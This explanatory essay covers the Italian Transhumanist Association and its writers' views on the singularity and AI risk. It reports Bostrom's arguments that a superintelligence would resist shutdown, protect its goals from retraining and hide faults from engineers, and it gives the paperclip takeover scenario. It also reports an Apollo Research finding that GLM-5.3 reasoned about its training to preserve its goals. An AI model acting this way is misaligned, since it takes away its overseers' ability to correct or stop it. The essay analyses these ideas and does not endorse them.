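# The Associazione Italiana Transumanisti on Superintelligence, the Singularity and AI Risk

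## What is the Associazione Italiana Transumanisti, and who speaks for it?

The Associazione Italiana Transumanisti (AIT), in English the Italian Transhumanist Association, is the larger of two groups that began promoting transhumanism in Italy in the 2000s. Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, for instance by slowing ageing or strengthening body and mind. The AIT put biology and medicine first, but it belonged to an international movement in which many people also expected machines to surpass the human mind. The AIT's leading writers, Riccardo Campa, Stefano Vaj and Giulio Prisco, all took positions on this.

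Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in 1998, uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skill. A chess program that beats every human player is not superintelligent, because it is superhuman at only one thing.

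Bostrom also supplied the standard term for the worst dangers, "existential risk". In a 2002 paper he defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. He counted a future in which people survive but can never develop into anything beyond the human as an existential disaster of the second kind.

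### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function takes an infinite value, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Astronomers use the word for the centre of a black hole. Its use for the human future goes back to the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann remarked in conversation that accelerating technology seemed to be bringing the human race towards a singularity, beyond which its affairs could not continue as we know them. In *Il culto della singolarità*, Campa (2018) traces the idea from von Neumann through several later writers. Three of them gave notably different definitions of it.

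In the mid-1960s, the British mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He was nonetheless an optimist, and Campa points out that during the Cold War Good thought human survival depended on building the machine.

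Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, focused on the limit to prediction. He wrote in 1983 that once we create intelligences greater than our own, the world will pass far beyond our understanding. He had met this problem as a novelist, because an author who wanted to set a believable story a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth and attributed it to the imminent creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence.

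Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the term, defined the singularity more loosely, as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly different afterwards. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, so his version lacks Good's sharp division between people and machines.

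A person can accept one of these definitions and reject the others. Technology might permanently transform life without any machine redesigning itself, and a machine might improve itself slowly enough for people to follow. Only Good's definition includes the problem of control. Campa uses "singularitarian" for someone who trusts in the coming singularity, and he stresses that a transhumanist need not be one.

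### The association and its officers

James Hughes, an American sociologist and former executive director of the WTA, dates the founding of the AIT to 2005 in *Stefano Vaj and the Complicated Politics of Italian Transhumanism* (2009). He wrote the article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank close to the movement. Hughes is a good witness because he worked with several of the people involved, but the date comes from him, not from the association's 2008 manifesto. That document, Campa's *Manifesto dei transumanisti italiani*, mentions the AIT's founding without dating it.

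The AIT was loosely affiliated with the WTA, the international umbrella body that later renamed itself Humanity+. In the manifesto, Campa writes that the WTA declares itself apolitical and non-denominational, and argues that national groups need a more definite character of their own. Texts that Bostrom or others wrote for the WTA are therefore weak evidence of what the Italians thought.

The association published a journal, *Divenire* ("Becoming"), which had reached three issues by October 2009. In the IEET article, Vaj called it an academic magazine with contributors from technoprogressive, futurist, posthumanist and even libertarian backgrounds. A year later the AIT hosted TransVision, the movement's periodic international conference, at the Leonardo da Vinci science museum in Milan. Guerra, in *Transvision 2010 Verso il Futurismo Scientifico*, excitedly announced the event as a marriage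 of science and Italian Futurism. The speakers included Ben Goertzel, the American researcher who did much to popularize the term AGI.

Riccardo Campa, a sociologist born in Mantua in 1967, teaches at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. He founded the AIT and was its president when it adopted the manifesto in 2008. He was still president in July 2010, according to the conference's speaker list, *Transumanisti Transvision Ottobre 2010 SPEAKERS anteprima* (2010). Much of his work is in the sociology of science and the history of ideas, which makes his own views harder to identify than those of the others. *Il culto della singolarità* mostly describes what singularitarians believe, and a sentence quoted out of context can easily be mistaken for his own view.

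Stefano Vaj is a lawyer whose best-known book, *Biopolitica*, deals with biotechnology. In February 2009, the podcast The Future And You introduced him as a member of the AIT's board with offices in Milan and Brussels, and that October Hughes called him the association's national secretary. His Italian critics wrote in February 2010 that Campa had offered him the post more than two years before, so he had probably held it since about the beginning of 2008.

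Giulio Prisco, born in Naples in 1957, trained as a theoretical physicist and worked at CERN and the European Space Agency before becoming a consultant on information technology and virtual reality. Hughes lists him with Campa among the AIT's founders. Prisco also sat on the boards of the WTA and the IEET, so of the three he had the closest ties to the English-speaking movement. By 2024 he was the AIT's president.

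### The split

Vaj's political past divided the Italian movement. According to Hughes, he had once directed the Italian branch of GRECE, a French intellectual circle of the far right. Fabio Albertario, a libertarian who ran the transhumanist website Estropico, led about half a dozen people out of the AIT to form the Italian Transhumanist Network, which Humanity+ recognised as a second Italian chapter. Hughes thought an older quarrel between libertarians and the left lay behind the split, but the Network's founders attributed it to Campa's decision to make Vaj national secretary.

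IEET's *The Complicated Politics of Italian Transhumanism Part 2* (2010) argued that Vaj led a current that took its ideas from the neofascist writer Giorgio Locchi, that publishers specialising in far-right books had issued his work, and that the AIT had opened *Divenire* to other writers from the same milieu. It described this as infiltration. Its concern was that the public would come to equate transhumanism with neofascism. It did not accuse the association as a whole of neofascism or insist on expulsions.

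Vaj had answered earlier versions of the accusation in the IEET's 2009 article. He called himself an outspoken critic of fascist policies and said that he abhorred racial supremacy and imperialism, and that he had stopped working with GRECE in the early 1980s, when it began to present itself as a "New Right". He referred readers to the AIT's manifesto for his current politics. When the Network published its longer set of accusations, he declined to rebut them point by point and invited people to read his books and judge for themselves.

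Prisco (2008) had already done so in *Review of Stefano Vaj's Biopolitica*. He granted that the book's vocabulary, quotations and general atmosphere showed the strong influence of sensibilities found in parts of European neo-fascism. But he found no endorsement of policies he would call fascist, such as a police state, and no hatred of "inferior races". He found a radical transhumanism that treats the passage to superhumanity as something the species must now attempt, a defence of each community's right to choose its own way of life, and the claim that rights are products of culture. Prisco approved of all this and was Vaj's ally, so his favourable judgment carries less weight than his concession about the book's tone. Hughes had called the book "reassuringly bioliberal", but by the Network's account he later admitted that he had not read it.

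This dispute shows how little the members' shared transhumanism committed them to one another's ideas, although nobody in it argued about machine intelligence. Francesco Boco, one of the *Divenire* writers whom the Network had named, replied under the IEET text that no one had ever asked him to write the AIT's "official line".

### What binds the association and what binds only its authors

The manifesto comes closest to such a line. Campa drafted it after long discussions among the members. According to its closing note, Giuseppe Lucchini, Alberto Masala, Prisco and Vaj contributed suggestions and corrections, and the AIT's National Council approved and signed the text on 11 February 2008. The English version, *Italian Transhumanist Manifesto*, adds that the vote was unanimous.

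Vaj made that translation, and in the IEET article he claims to have co-drafted the manifesto, which is a larger role than he is given in the Italian note. His translation is free in places, so the Italian text is safer to rely on for exact wording. For example, the Italian expresses the wish to see Italy and Europe lead a new phase of development, but in the English the human race leads it.

The manifesto's central idea is self-directed evolution, meaning that humanity can and should move from blind evolution to evolution that it steers consciously. Campa lists artificial intelligence among the sciences whose challenge the movement accepts, alongside biotechnology, cognitive science, robotics and nanotechnology. He commits the association to fight for public access to knowledge and technology, for secular institutions, and for a scientific conception of the world. The first concrete pledge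 is to repeal or radically change Law 40 of 2004, which restricted assisted reproduction and stem cell research. Campa mentions the singularity mainly to say that the movement should not base its present policies on it.

Members who accept these three points may otherwise define themselves as they like. The manifesto names the currents it is meant to unite: extropians, who favour the market and the open society; technoprogressives, who want social justice and a role for the state; and "overhumanists", who stress community and identity. Even unanimous approval of the manifesto therefore leaves much open, because a councillor who voted for it in 2008 agreed to fight for access to technology but could still hold almost any view about what machines will one day do.

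Prisco is the clearest case. The manifesto he contributed to states that transhumanism is not a religion and must not be defined as one, though it allows that a religious doctrine might accommodate transhumanism. Prisco later became a prominent member of the Turing Church. Campa reports that the group's adherents hope their distant descendants will use technology to raise the dead. Prisco broke no rule of the association by joining, and the association did not adopt his hope. The same is true of his later argument for speeding up AI.

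The same applies to everything else the three men published, including articles the AIT itself printed, even when an officer's title appears at the head of the text. In Lehtonen's interview *On Transhumanism and European Left*, which the AIT reproduces on its website, Campa appears as "AIT Chair". He calls for robots to take over involuntary work, a "citizen salary" for everyone, and artificial meat in place of slaughtered animals. The manifesto contains neither of the last two proposals. These are Campa's opinions, and he qualifies several of his answers with the words "in my view".

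## Did the association expect a technological singularity?

The AIT as a body did not expect a singularity, though it did not rule one out. In the 2008 manifesto, Campa treats the singularity as a guess about the future that should not be the basis of the association's politics. Vaj, Campa and Prisco each later discussed the idea in their own names, and their views differed widely.

### The manifesto's answer

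According to the manifesto, transhumanists disagree about politics, religion and the image of science. On the image of science, Campa describes two tendencies. Some transhumanists stay close to academic science and regard forecasts, utopias and science fiction as little more than an amusement or a useful exercise. Others treat technologies that do not yet exist as articles of faith, merely because eminent futurologists or novelists have predicted them. The two groups disagree mainly about immortality, the singularity and mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer.

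Campa sides with the cautious, arguing that futurology is not a science because it deals with things that may be possible but do not exist. In his view, futurologists can explore where present activities might lead, as long as they do not claim certainty. He concludes that transhumanist politics should include a technology only once it exists and experiments have proved it. Present policies therefore cannot rest on "mere ipotesi futuribili" (mere hypotheses about possible futures), and he gives mind uploading and the singularity as examples.

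Campa worried partly about the movement's reputation. Critics accused transhumanists of belonging to a cult preparing the arrival of a machine god. As he summarized the charge, a spiritual being would enter a worldwide network of intelligent computers, people would upload their minds into it, willingly or not, and the dead would rise. The machine would then spread through the universe and turn inert matter into thinking matter. Other critics called transhumanists charlatans who saw computing power double every eighteen months and concluded that the singularity was certain and near. Campa thought the movement was partly to blame for these attacks because it had speculated in public. He promised that the Italians would avoid overly bold speculation and, as a first step, drastically limit their use of the word "immortality".

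Campa's other reasons would hold even if the press were friendly. Belief in the singularity could become a new *opium populi* ("opium of the people"), as Marx called religion. Activists might stop fighting for access to real technologies, such as in vitro fertilisation, artificial organs and broadband, and wait for an improbable salvation by a "Computer-God". They might also neglect when, where and for whom new technology arrives, which Campa thinks makes all the difference to actual people. Some English-speaking transhumanists had the same complaint. IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*, which advertised a talk by the futurist Jamais Cascio, criticised leading singularity proponents for describing the future "in language devoid of politics and culture".

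Campa does not keep strictly to his rule about existing technology. Elsewhere in the manifesto he calls for immediate preparation for rejuvenation therapies, which did not exist in 2008. He warns that if only the rich could live in good health for two hundred years, the excluded might turn to violence, so public access should be arranged before the therapies arrive. He says the same reasoning applies to robotics, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. The AIT was thus willing to plan for technologies that did not yet exist, so Campa's rule does not fully explain why it set the singularity aside. It seems to have done so because Campa found the singularity implausible.

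The manifesto contains one long-range scenario, which Campa offers as the more plausible one if we must speculate. He takes it from *Moralités postmodernes*, by the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard. In it, our successors have to leave the Earth to survive its death, and they resemble a space caravan of frightened cyborgs and mutants far more than a divine supermachine that contains every consciousness. They are stronger and more intelligent than present humans but still weaker than the forces of nature. Campa evidently expected humanity to change profoundly, but he doubted that a machine would take over the process and bring it to a triumphant end.

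### How common was the belief?

Campa cites a WTA survey of its members to show that the cautious were the majority. Of the respondents, 19% found the WTA's line too utopian, futurological and science-fictional, 8% found it too pragmatic, and 73% thought the balance about right. He concedes that these figures mean little unless we know how respondents understood that line. He gives more weight to the finding that only 7% believed earthly immortality was achievable, while the other 93% defined transhumanism in terms of longer life. None of these figures measures belief in the singularity. For example, a member could expect superintelligent machines within decades and still find the WTA's line balanced.

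The WTA had asked its members a question closer to the singularity. Almost a third of the respondents to its third survey predicted that emerging technologies would cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040", according to Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, a critical commentary written the day after the survey's release. Reynolds took "cataclysmic" to mean harmful and was surprised that people would promote technologies they expected to cause harm. The manifesto omits this result, though its figures on religion match those of the December 2007 survey, which 760 members answered, a response rate of 20%, as Campa (2026) reports in *Transumanesimo e religioni*.

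That question is only a rough guide to belief in the singularity. The IEET later asked its own audience about a similar statement, with the date moved to 2050. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes (2013) found that only 52% of supporters of singularitarianism agreed with the statement, compared with 31% of non-supporters. Almost half of all respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, but Hughes admitted that it was unclear what the supporters had in mind.

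More people expected a singularity when the question was looser. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reports a poll of 818 people in which 56.5% chose "accelerating progress, then Singularity" as their prediction for the next 50 to 100 years. He had recruited many of them through the social media accounts of well-known transhumanists, so they may not have been typical. The question also covered a much longer period than the one put to the WTA's members. A singularity by mid-century was probably a minority expectation when the AIT adopted its manifesto, as Hughes (2012) says in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, but the vaguer idea of a singularity had wide support. None of these polls gives separate results for Italians.

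### Vaj's futurism of the will

Vaj shared the fear expressed in the manifesto that belief in the singularity would make activists passive. In *Transhumanism and Futurism of the Will*, an interview Guerra conducted for H+ Magazine in 2014 or earlier, Vaj contrasted a "futurism of the will" with a "weather forecast" futurism. He said transhumanists should describe what might happen "if we want it to". To him, Kurzweil and others seemed to suggest that unlimited progress would come whatever anyone did. He called this idea "deeply demobilising" because it reduces organised transhumanists to cheerleaders for an automatic process.

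Vaj dismissed much of the scepticism about technology's possibilities as ridiculous. He differs here from the manifesto he helped to draft. Campa wanted to confine politics to technologies that already work, but Vaj thought the point of politics was to choose a future that does not yet exist and bring it about.

The charge of passivity best fits people who think the singularity will arrive on schedule, since they have little reason to campaign for it. But Hughes describes singularitarians who argue that every other human project is pointless next to bringing about a quick and positive singularity. These people have a cause, although they may neglect everything else for it. Vaj's objection therefore applies to belief in inevitability, and a person can drop that belief while still expecting machines to surpass us.

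Vaj also objected on factual grounds that many people think technology has been accelerating much less than it did from about 1870 to 1970, even if it has not actually slowed down. Kurzweil's forecast relies on exponential growth. Computing power that doubles every eighteen months, for example, grows about a hundredfold in ten years and about ten thousandfold in twenty. If it gained only a fixed amount each year, progress would continue but there would be no explosion. Vaj could therefore accept that technology was still advancing but deny that it was advancing exponentially.

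The slowdown is over in AI. The leading systems improved extremely fast in 2025 and 2026, and can now do mathematical, scientific and programming work that no machine could do when Vaj gave the interview. This does not refute him outright, because he was talking about technology as a whole, and rapid progress in AI does not prove that transport or energy has regained the momentum of 1870 to 1970. But most versions of the singularity depend on AI, so his factual objection to Kurzweil is much weaker than it was. His point about the will holds up better, because companies and governments chose to spend enormous sums on AI and could have chosen otherwise.

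Asked directly about the singularity, Vaj said he had done all he could to remove its religious overtones. He rejected the picture of infinitely good and wise beings arriving to rescue us, and wanted to return to the original metaphor from physics. A physicist who finds a singularity in a theory concludes that the theory has stopped working, not that something really is infinite. Likewise, a historical singularity is a change so radical that our present tools of prediction fail.

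This is close to Vinge's definition, except that Vinge attributed the failure of prediction to minds greater than ours, which Vaj's version does not require. Vaj complained that Kurzweil, by constantly comparing the processing power of computers with that of human brains, kept humanity as the measure of everything, a habit Vaj thought transhumanists should outgrow. Elsewhere in the interview he compared the changes technology now makes possible to the Neolithic revolution, when people took up farming. A change of that kind could meet his definition without any thinking machine.

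A definition this broad is easy to defend, but it gives little indication of what will happen or when. Vaj also used the word for the transhumanist will that such a break in history should take place. He wanted a singularity, in his sense of the word, but declined to predict that one would happen.

### Campa on the singularity as a religion

Vaj wanted to remove religion from the idea of the singularity, but Campa argues in *Il culto della singolarità* (2018) that it was there from the start. Campa was by then a former president of the AIT, and Beninati (2015) had already introduced him as its honorary president. He credits earlier scholars, including Paura (2016) in *Singularity believers and the new utopia of transhumanism*, with noticing that singularitarian belief starts from scientific premises and strays into religion and metaphysics. His own thesis is that this is no accident, because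 European intellectuals have looked for a religion compatible with modern science for centuries, from the deists of the Enlightenment to Auguste Comte's religion of humanity. He considers the singularity perhaps the boldest attempt so far.

He sorts the theorists into five paradigms, according to the science on which they drew:

- **Biological.** The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin used "singularity" for the great leaps of evolution, such as the appearance of life and of human beings. He expected a final leap that would coincide with the coming of a cosmic Christ. Campa puts the English biologist Julian Huxley beside him, because Huxley wanted to build a religion on science and gave transhumanism its name.
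- **Cybernetic.** Von Neumann compared living organisms with computers and studied what a machine would need in order to reproduce itself.
- **Informatic.** Good and Vinge made machine intelligence the cause of the break.
- **Robotic.** Hans Moravec, a robotics engineer, described robots as humanity's children and heirs. In 1999 he predicted that they would match human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050.
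- **Hybrid.** Kurzweil expects humans and machines to merge.

Campa's best evidence comes from *The Singularity Is Near*, where Kurzweil recounts Bill Gates telling him that his optimism is almost a religious faith. Kurzweil replies that we need a new religion. When Gates asks whether it has a God, Kurzweil answers, "Not yet, but there will be", because the universe will wake up once intelligence has saturated its matter and energy. Campa connects this outlook with Kurzweil's Unitarian upbringing, in which he studied one religion for six months before moving on to the next.

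The thesis is much less convincing for the cybernetic and informatic paradigms. Campa quotes no religious aim from von Neumann, Good or Vinge, and their arguments do not require one. An idea's origins also don't determine whether it is true, so Teilhard's beliefs have no bearing on whether Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is correct.

Campa's history also gives Vaj some support. Campa notes that von Neumann, who knew Gibbon's history of Rome's decline by heart, did not think progress was inevitable and said that human curiosity about science might one day cease. Campa says a singularity could arrive even then, if machines learned to reproduce without us. The Italian sociologist Luciano Gallino called the building of machines by other machines "recursive automation", and Campa points out that it is already happening, though not yet autonomously.

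He treats belief in the singularity with sympathy but never argues that it is true. He begins by describing the singularity as a future event that already distorts present life, as a black hole distorts the space around it. He immediately adds that such a theory would make eminent sociologists jump, and offers a more conventional version in which ever faster social change is leading us towards the singularity. In his closing lines he attributes to singularitarians the deep conviction that all peoples can embrace the idea, then writes that if they do not, the Singularity will embrace them. He is probably speaking in the believers' voice there, since he has just said that he is writing as a historian of ideas, although the line sounds like a profession of faith when read alone.

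The article nonetheless seems to conflict with the manifesto. In 2008 Campa called the idea of a transhumanist religion wholly fanciful, but ten years later he wrote that the founders of transhumanism had consciously tried to create one. The two statements are compatible if the first is about the Italian members and the second about the movement's origins. But the machine god that he had presented in the manifesto as a hostile caricature looks much like what he later reports from Moravec and Kurzweil, who both expected the whole universe to become conscious. The critics had described views that some transhumanists really held, but wrongly attributed them to all transhumanists.

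Campa's 2026 article on transhumanism and religion distinguishes a "wet" transhumanism, which relies on medicine to extend life, from a "dry" one, which relies on AI. Followers of the dry kind see longer life as a way to survive until the singularity lets them merge with machines. Even the atheists among them disagree about mind uploading, and a common objection is that a digital copy "wouldn't be you". Campa concludes that most early transhumanists wanted a radically longer life, while a minority, often identified with singularitarianism, sought technological immortality.

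This brings him back to the manifesto's position, and he again calls uploading and related ideas "ipotesi futuribili". His numbers are less secure than his conclusion. He admits that nobody can say how many people belong to the wet and dry groups, and he relies partly on his own observation as a long-standing insider. He also uses the 2012 poll for its figures on religion but leaves out results that fit his argument less well. Besides the 56.5% who predicted a singularity, Pellissier found that 72.3% counted immortality among their top ambitions. The sample was self-selected, and an ambition is not a forecast, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea of a small minority.

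### Prisco's Turing Church

Prisco embraced the religious reading that the manifesto had tried to keep out of public argument. According to Campa, the Turing Church had about a thousand adherents in 2018. They expect technology to resurrect the dead and our descendants to join a community of godlike beings among the stars. In *Tales of the Turing Church*, Prisco warns readers that this is not their grandfather's religion. He then restates it more simply, saying that God exists, controls reality, will raise the dead and will remake the universe, and concludes that it may be our grandparents' religion after all, in different words.

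Campa presents the church as the latest stage in the search for a scientific religion, but its creed is not quite singularitarian. Prisco puts the resurrection in the far future and believes the godlike intelligences already exist. Unlike Kurzweil's timetable, his hope does not depend on machines surpassing human intelligence this century.

In the manifesto, Campa left to "fanta-theology" the idea that all matter might become a single divine, thinking being, and said that nobody could be certain of surviving, let alone of rising again. But Campa reports that Prisco, who had contributed to the manifesto, later argued that transhumanism could itself be a religion. Prisco was one of the main advocates of this view and became the AIT's president, though only about eight of the 760 respondents to the 2007 survey gave "transhumanist" as their religion.

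## Did its writers think intelligent machines could endanger humanity?

Vaj and Campa both thought machines could be very dangerous, but neither expected them to rise up against humanity. Vaj called that fear a myth and argued against it at some length. Campa worried about what states would do with robots. Prisco expects machines to far surpass biological humans, but he believes people will merge with them, and he welcomes the prospect. These are personal opinions from interviews and books, not positions from the manifesto.

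### Vaj on the revolt of the machines

Vaj made his case in the H+ Magazine interview in which he called for a "futurism of the will". The interview is undated, but he probably gave it between 2012 and the summer of 2014, because in it he cites Campa's 2012 treatise on Futurist philosophy, and an Italian blog reposted Guerra's text in September 2014. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which brought the danger of AI to a wide public, appeared only in July 2014.

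Vaj dismissed the hope that perfectly benevolent machines will rescue us, and told Guerra that the "Uprising of the Machines" is the same myth in dystopian form. He complained that it keeps returning, made respectable by the precautionary principle, the rule that we should hold back a technology until we have good evidence that it is safe.

In the story he rejects, growing computing power automatically produces AGI. The machines can pass for human in conversation, and they also behave like humans and are "Darwinian in every sense". Good's intelligence explosion follows, and the machines then replace the human species more or less violently.

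Good's argument does not depend on the Darwinian part. Vaj calls a system Darwinian if selection has given it a tendency to behave in ways that serve "competitive self-perpetuation and growth". Animals have that tendency because they descend from animals that survived and bred. A computer has no such ancestry, however fast its processor. Vaj thinks people who fear a revolt have pictured the machine as a rather human kind of animal.

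Vaj then distinguishes between danger, intelligence and Darwinian behaviour. A thing can be dangerous without being intelligent or Darwinian. A Darwinian system can be dangerous without much intelligence, and his examples are the AIDS virus and the runaway self-replicating nanomachine that the American computer scientist Bill Joy warned about. A computer can be "unlimitedly intelligent and boundlessly dangerous" without being Darwinian or having any motives of its own. Its users, whom Vaj calls its "human peripherals", may give it harmful aims. Its software may contain bugs, or may lead deterministically to results that nobody foresaw.

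This is a large concession from someone trying to calm people down. Vaj claims that advanced AI needs no will to power to do harm, not that it is safe. People have little reason to feel relieved when they hear that a computer could be boundlessly dangerous by accident.

His examples also leave open whether autonomy makes a dangerous machine worse. Vaj argues that nobody can prove a priori that a horse is more dangerous than a motorcycle ridden by a hooligan, even though the horse has far more autonomy. He is right, but a realistic chance of a very bad outcome is enough reason to worry about AI. The comparison also leaves out that autonomy removes the easiest way of stopping a dangerous thing, though it may not make the thing more harmful on average. Police can stop the motorcycle by arresting the hooligan, but a bolting horse is still a problem without its rider.

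Vaj's other example is the military drone, which was gradually replacing the bomber in ground attacks when he gave the interview. He points out that the motive for a drone strike lies entirely outside the drone. Greater intelligence makes the drone more effective, just as a larger yield does for a bomb, but it doesn't give the drone a purpose.

Vaj concludes that a person at a keyboard with a clever device is, for all practical purposes, equivalent to a system in which a machine also plays the person's part. Both are dangerous to whoever they target, and the fully automatic system is "no more and no less" so. This holds only if the machine that replaces the person has the same aims and restraint. Vaj assumes that it does, but the main question for people who worry about superintelligence is whether it would.

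### Campa on combat robots

Campa also thought the danger came from the people who use the technology. When Lehtonen asked him for the three greatest hazards of transhumanist technologies, he named access restricted to the rich or to gangsters, overpopulation if people lived for centuries and kept having children, and combat robots. He did not mention superintelligence. He said a country could use very sophisticated robots to conquer and dominate others, so peaceful countries should always try to own the most advanced technology in order to stop an invasion "with better machines".

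The remedy works only if the better machines do what their owners intend. Campa assumes they will, as Vaj does with his drone. If they did not, each peaceful country that followed Campa's advice would add to the danger.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom doubts that assumption. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he cautioned that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into facilities for making them. It has no grudge against people, but they and everything they live on are made of matter it could use.

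Bostrom gave the reasoning behind the example in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and again in *Superintelligence*. The first of its two parts is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom sees nothing paradoxical in a superintelligence that cares only about counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the digits of pi. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a more intelligent machine will be better at achieving its goals but will not necessarily have wiser ones.

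Some philosophers reject this, arguing that if there are moral truths that any sufficiently rational being would discover and feel bound by, a superintelligence would stop making paperclips once it had thought hard enough. Bostrom replies that his thesis holds even then, because a machine could be good enough at planning and prediction to be powerful without being rational in that richer sense.

The other part is instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, so we can guess at some of their behaviour without knowing those goals. Bostrom lists five such means: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had published a similar list in 2008.

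Self-preservation illustrates this reasoning. Let *p* be the probability that a machine's goal is achieved if the machine keeps running, and *q* the probability if someone switches it off. Whenever *p* is greater than *q*, staying on serves the goal. The content of the goal hardly matters. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that looks for a cure for malaria are both more likely to achieve their goals if they keep running, so both have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if they don't fear death or value their own existence.

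The same reasoning applies to goals. If engineers plan to make the paperclip machine care about staples, it can predict that this will lead to fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom thinks this reason is in a way more basic than survival, because an agent could accept its own end if a successor pursued the same goal.

These tendencies have exceptions. If the goal itself includes shutting down on request, *q* is no longer the lower number. A machine has no such reason if it cannot foresee being switched off or has no goal beyond its present task.

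### The paperclip machine under Vaj's premises

Neither Vaj nor Campa seems to have answered Bostrom by name. Vaj says in the interview that the fear of a revolt turns up "in the most unlikely circles", which may be aimed at fellow transhumanists, and Bostrom would be an obvious candidate. Prisco has named Bostrom but has not addressed his argument. In an interview published as Prisco and Kazlev (2024) in *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, Prisco mentions Bostrom's Oxford institute only to explain a pun in the name of another movement. A year earlier, Prisco had cited *Superintelligence* among the warnings about killer machines and paperclips, and said that such warnings did not impress him at all.

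Vaj says that a computer without motives of its own could be boundlessly dangerous because of its users or its programming, and this covers Bostrom's paperclip machine. The machine's goal came from a person, perhaps a factory owner who wanted more output, and the disaster follows from software doing exactly what its instructions imply. The machine is not human-like, since no human being wants only paperclips, and it is not Darwinian in Vaj's sense, since no process of selection gave it a drive to survive.

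Yet the machine behaves much as a Darwinian system would. It protects itself, expands, and competes for resources with anyone who wants them for something else. Vaj's definition attributes this behaviour to natural selection or something like it, while Bostrom attributes it to a capable planner pursuing almost any long-term goal. So Vaj's main objection, that machines have no evolutionary history to make them greedy, does not answer Bostrom's argument. It does count against people who expect AI to resent its servitude or enjoy power.

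Vaj and Bostrom also disagree about what kind of failure this would be. Vaj speaks of "altogether ordinary undesirable behaviours", but an ordinary fault, such as a bug in a payroll program, does not resist repair. If Bostrom is right, a sufficiently capable machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to conceal the fault and obstruct the repair, and it might be better at this than the engineers are at detecting it.

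Other critics have made Vaj's complaint directly against Bostrom. Quillette (2024) accepts that doom looks highly likely on Bostrom's premises, but calls those premises anthropomorphic and says that the probability drops once we dispute them. It draws on Adriana Placani of the University of Lisbon, who describes anthropomorphism in AI as a form of hype and a fallacy. The charge does not fit easily with Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Quillette's own more hopeful scenario assumes a much more human trait than anything Bostrom needs, since its superintelligence is curious and keeps a populated Earth as an "organism lab" while it mines the asteroids.

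A better defence of Vaj is that Bostrom's argument applies only to machines that have goals and plan for them over long periods, while Vaj's dangerous computer has no motivation of its own. Making a calculator faster does not give it a goal that self-preservation would serve. If advanced AI remained a tool that answers a question and then stops, instrumental convergence would not apply, and the dangers would be those that Vaj and Campa describe, bad users and bad software. Their disagreement with Bostrom is then about whether machines would continue to lack motives of their own.

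### Do motives stay outside the machine?

They plainly did for the drones of 2012. Recent language models are a harder case. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reports in "GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior" (October 2026) that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

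Vaj could fairly reply that these goals came from people, since the developers are the model's "human peripherals" and it seems to have been trying to serve them. But a goal that came from people can still operate in the model itself. A drone does nothing to keep its operator's intentions from changing, whereas GLM-5.3 sometimes considered, unprompted, how its behaviour in training would affect later models, apparently to protect a goal. Bostrom predicted this kind of goal-preserving reasoning, and it appeared without any struggle for survival among machines.

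The behaviour was occasional, and a model that reasons about its own training is very different from one that seizes resources. Still, the finding shows that Vaj's account of the drone does not apply to every intelligent machine.

Vaj's view that computers are not Darwinian has also become harder to defend. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it towards behaviour that scores well, and companies keep and build on the models that sell. This is a kind of selection, though not natural selection in the biologist's sense, because models do not breed. It could favour systems that are good at keeping people using them. Vaj's definition requires only that selection produced the tendency to self-perpetuation, not that the selection was natural.

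### Dangerous for whom?

Vaj also offers a defence that does not depend on how machines work. Even if a machine is dangerous, he says, "it remains to be seen for whom". He argues that humans, domestic animals, gods and machines rarely fight one another as separate classes. They form mixed groups that fight other groups of much the same composition, as when an army with drones attacks another army with drones.

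Vaj supports this with everyday behaviour. People spend money on keeping cats, tending gardens, painting pictures and dressing up an avatar in Second Life, an online virtual world, when that money could save a human life on the other side of the world, and they don't feel particularly bad about it. They evidently do not put every member of their own species ahead of everything else. Vaj infers that "humanity" is not a side in any real conflict. In the interview he traces the idea to Christianity and says he argued against it in an earlier essay, *Artificious Intelligences*.

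Vaj took this much further in *Intelligent Artificialities: Who Is Afraid of the Big, Bad AI – and Why*, a short 2023 book that Prisco has recommended as excellent. The interview was mainly about whether machines would turn on us, but in the book, written after the success of ChatGPT, Vaj asks why we should mind if they replaced us. He also attributes much of the alarm about AI to powerful institutions that fear losing their hold on public opinion.

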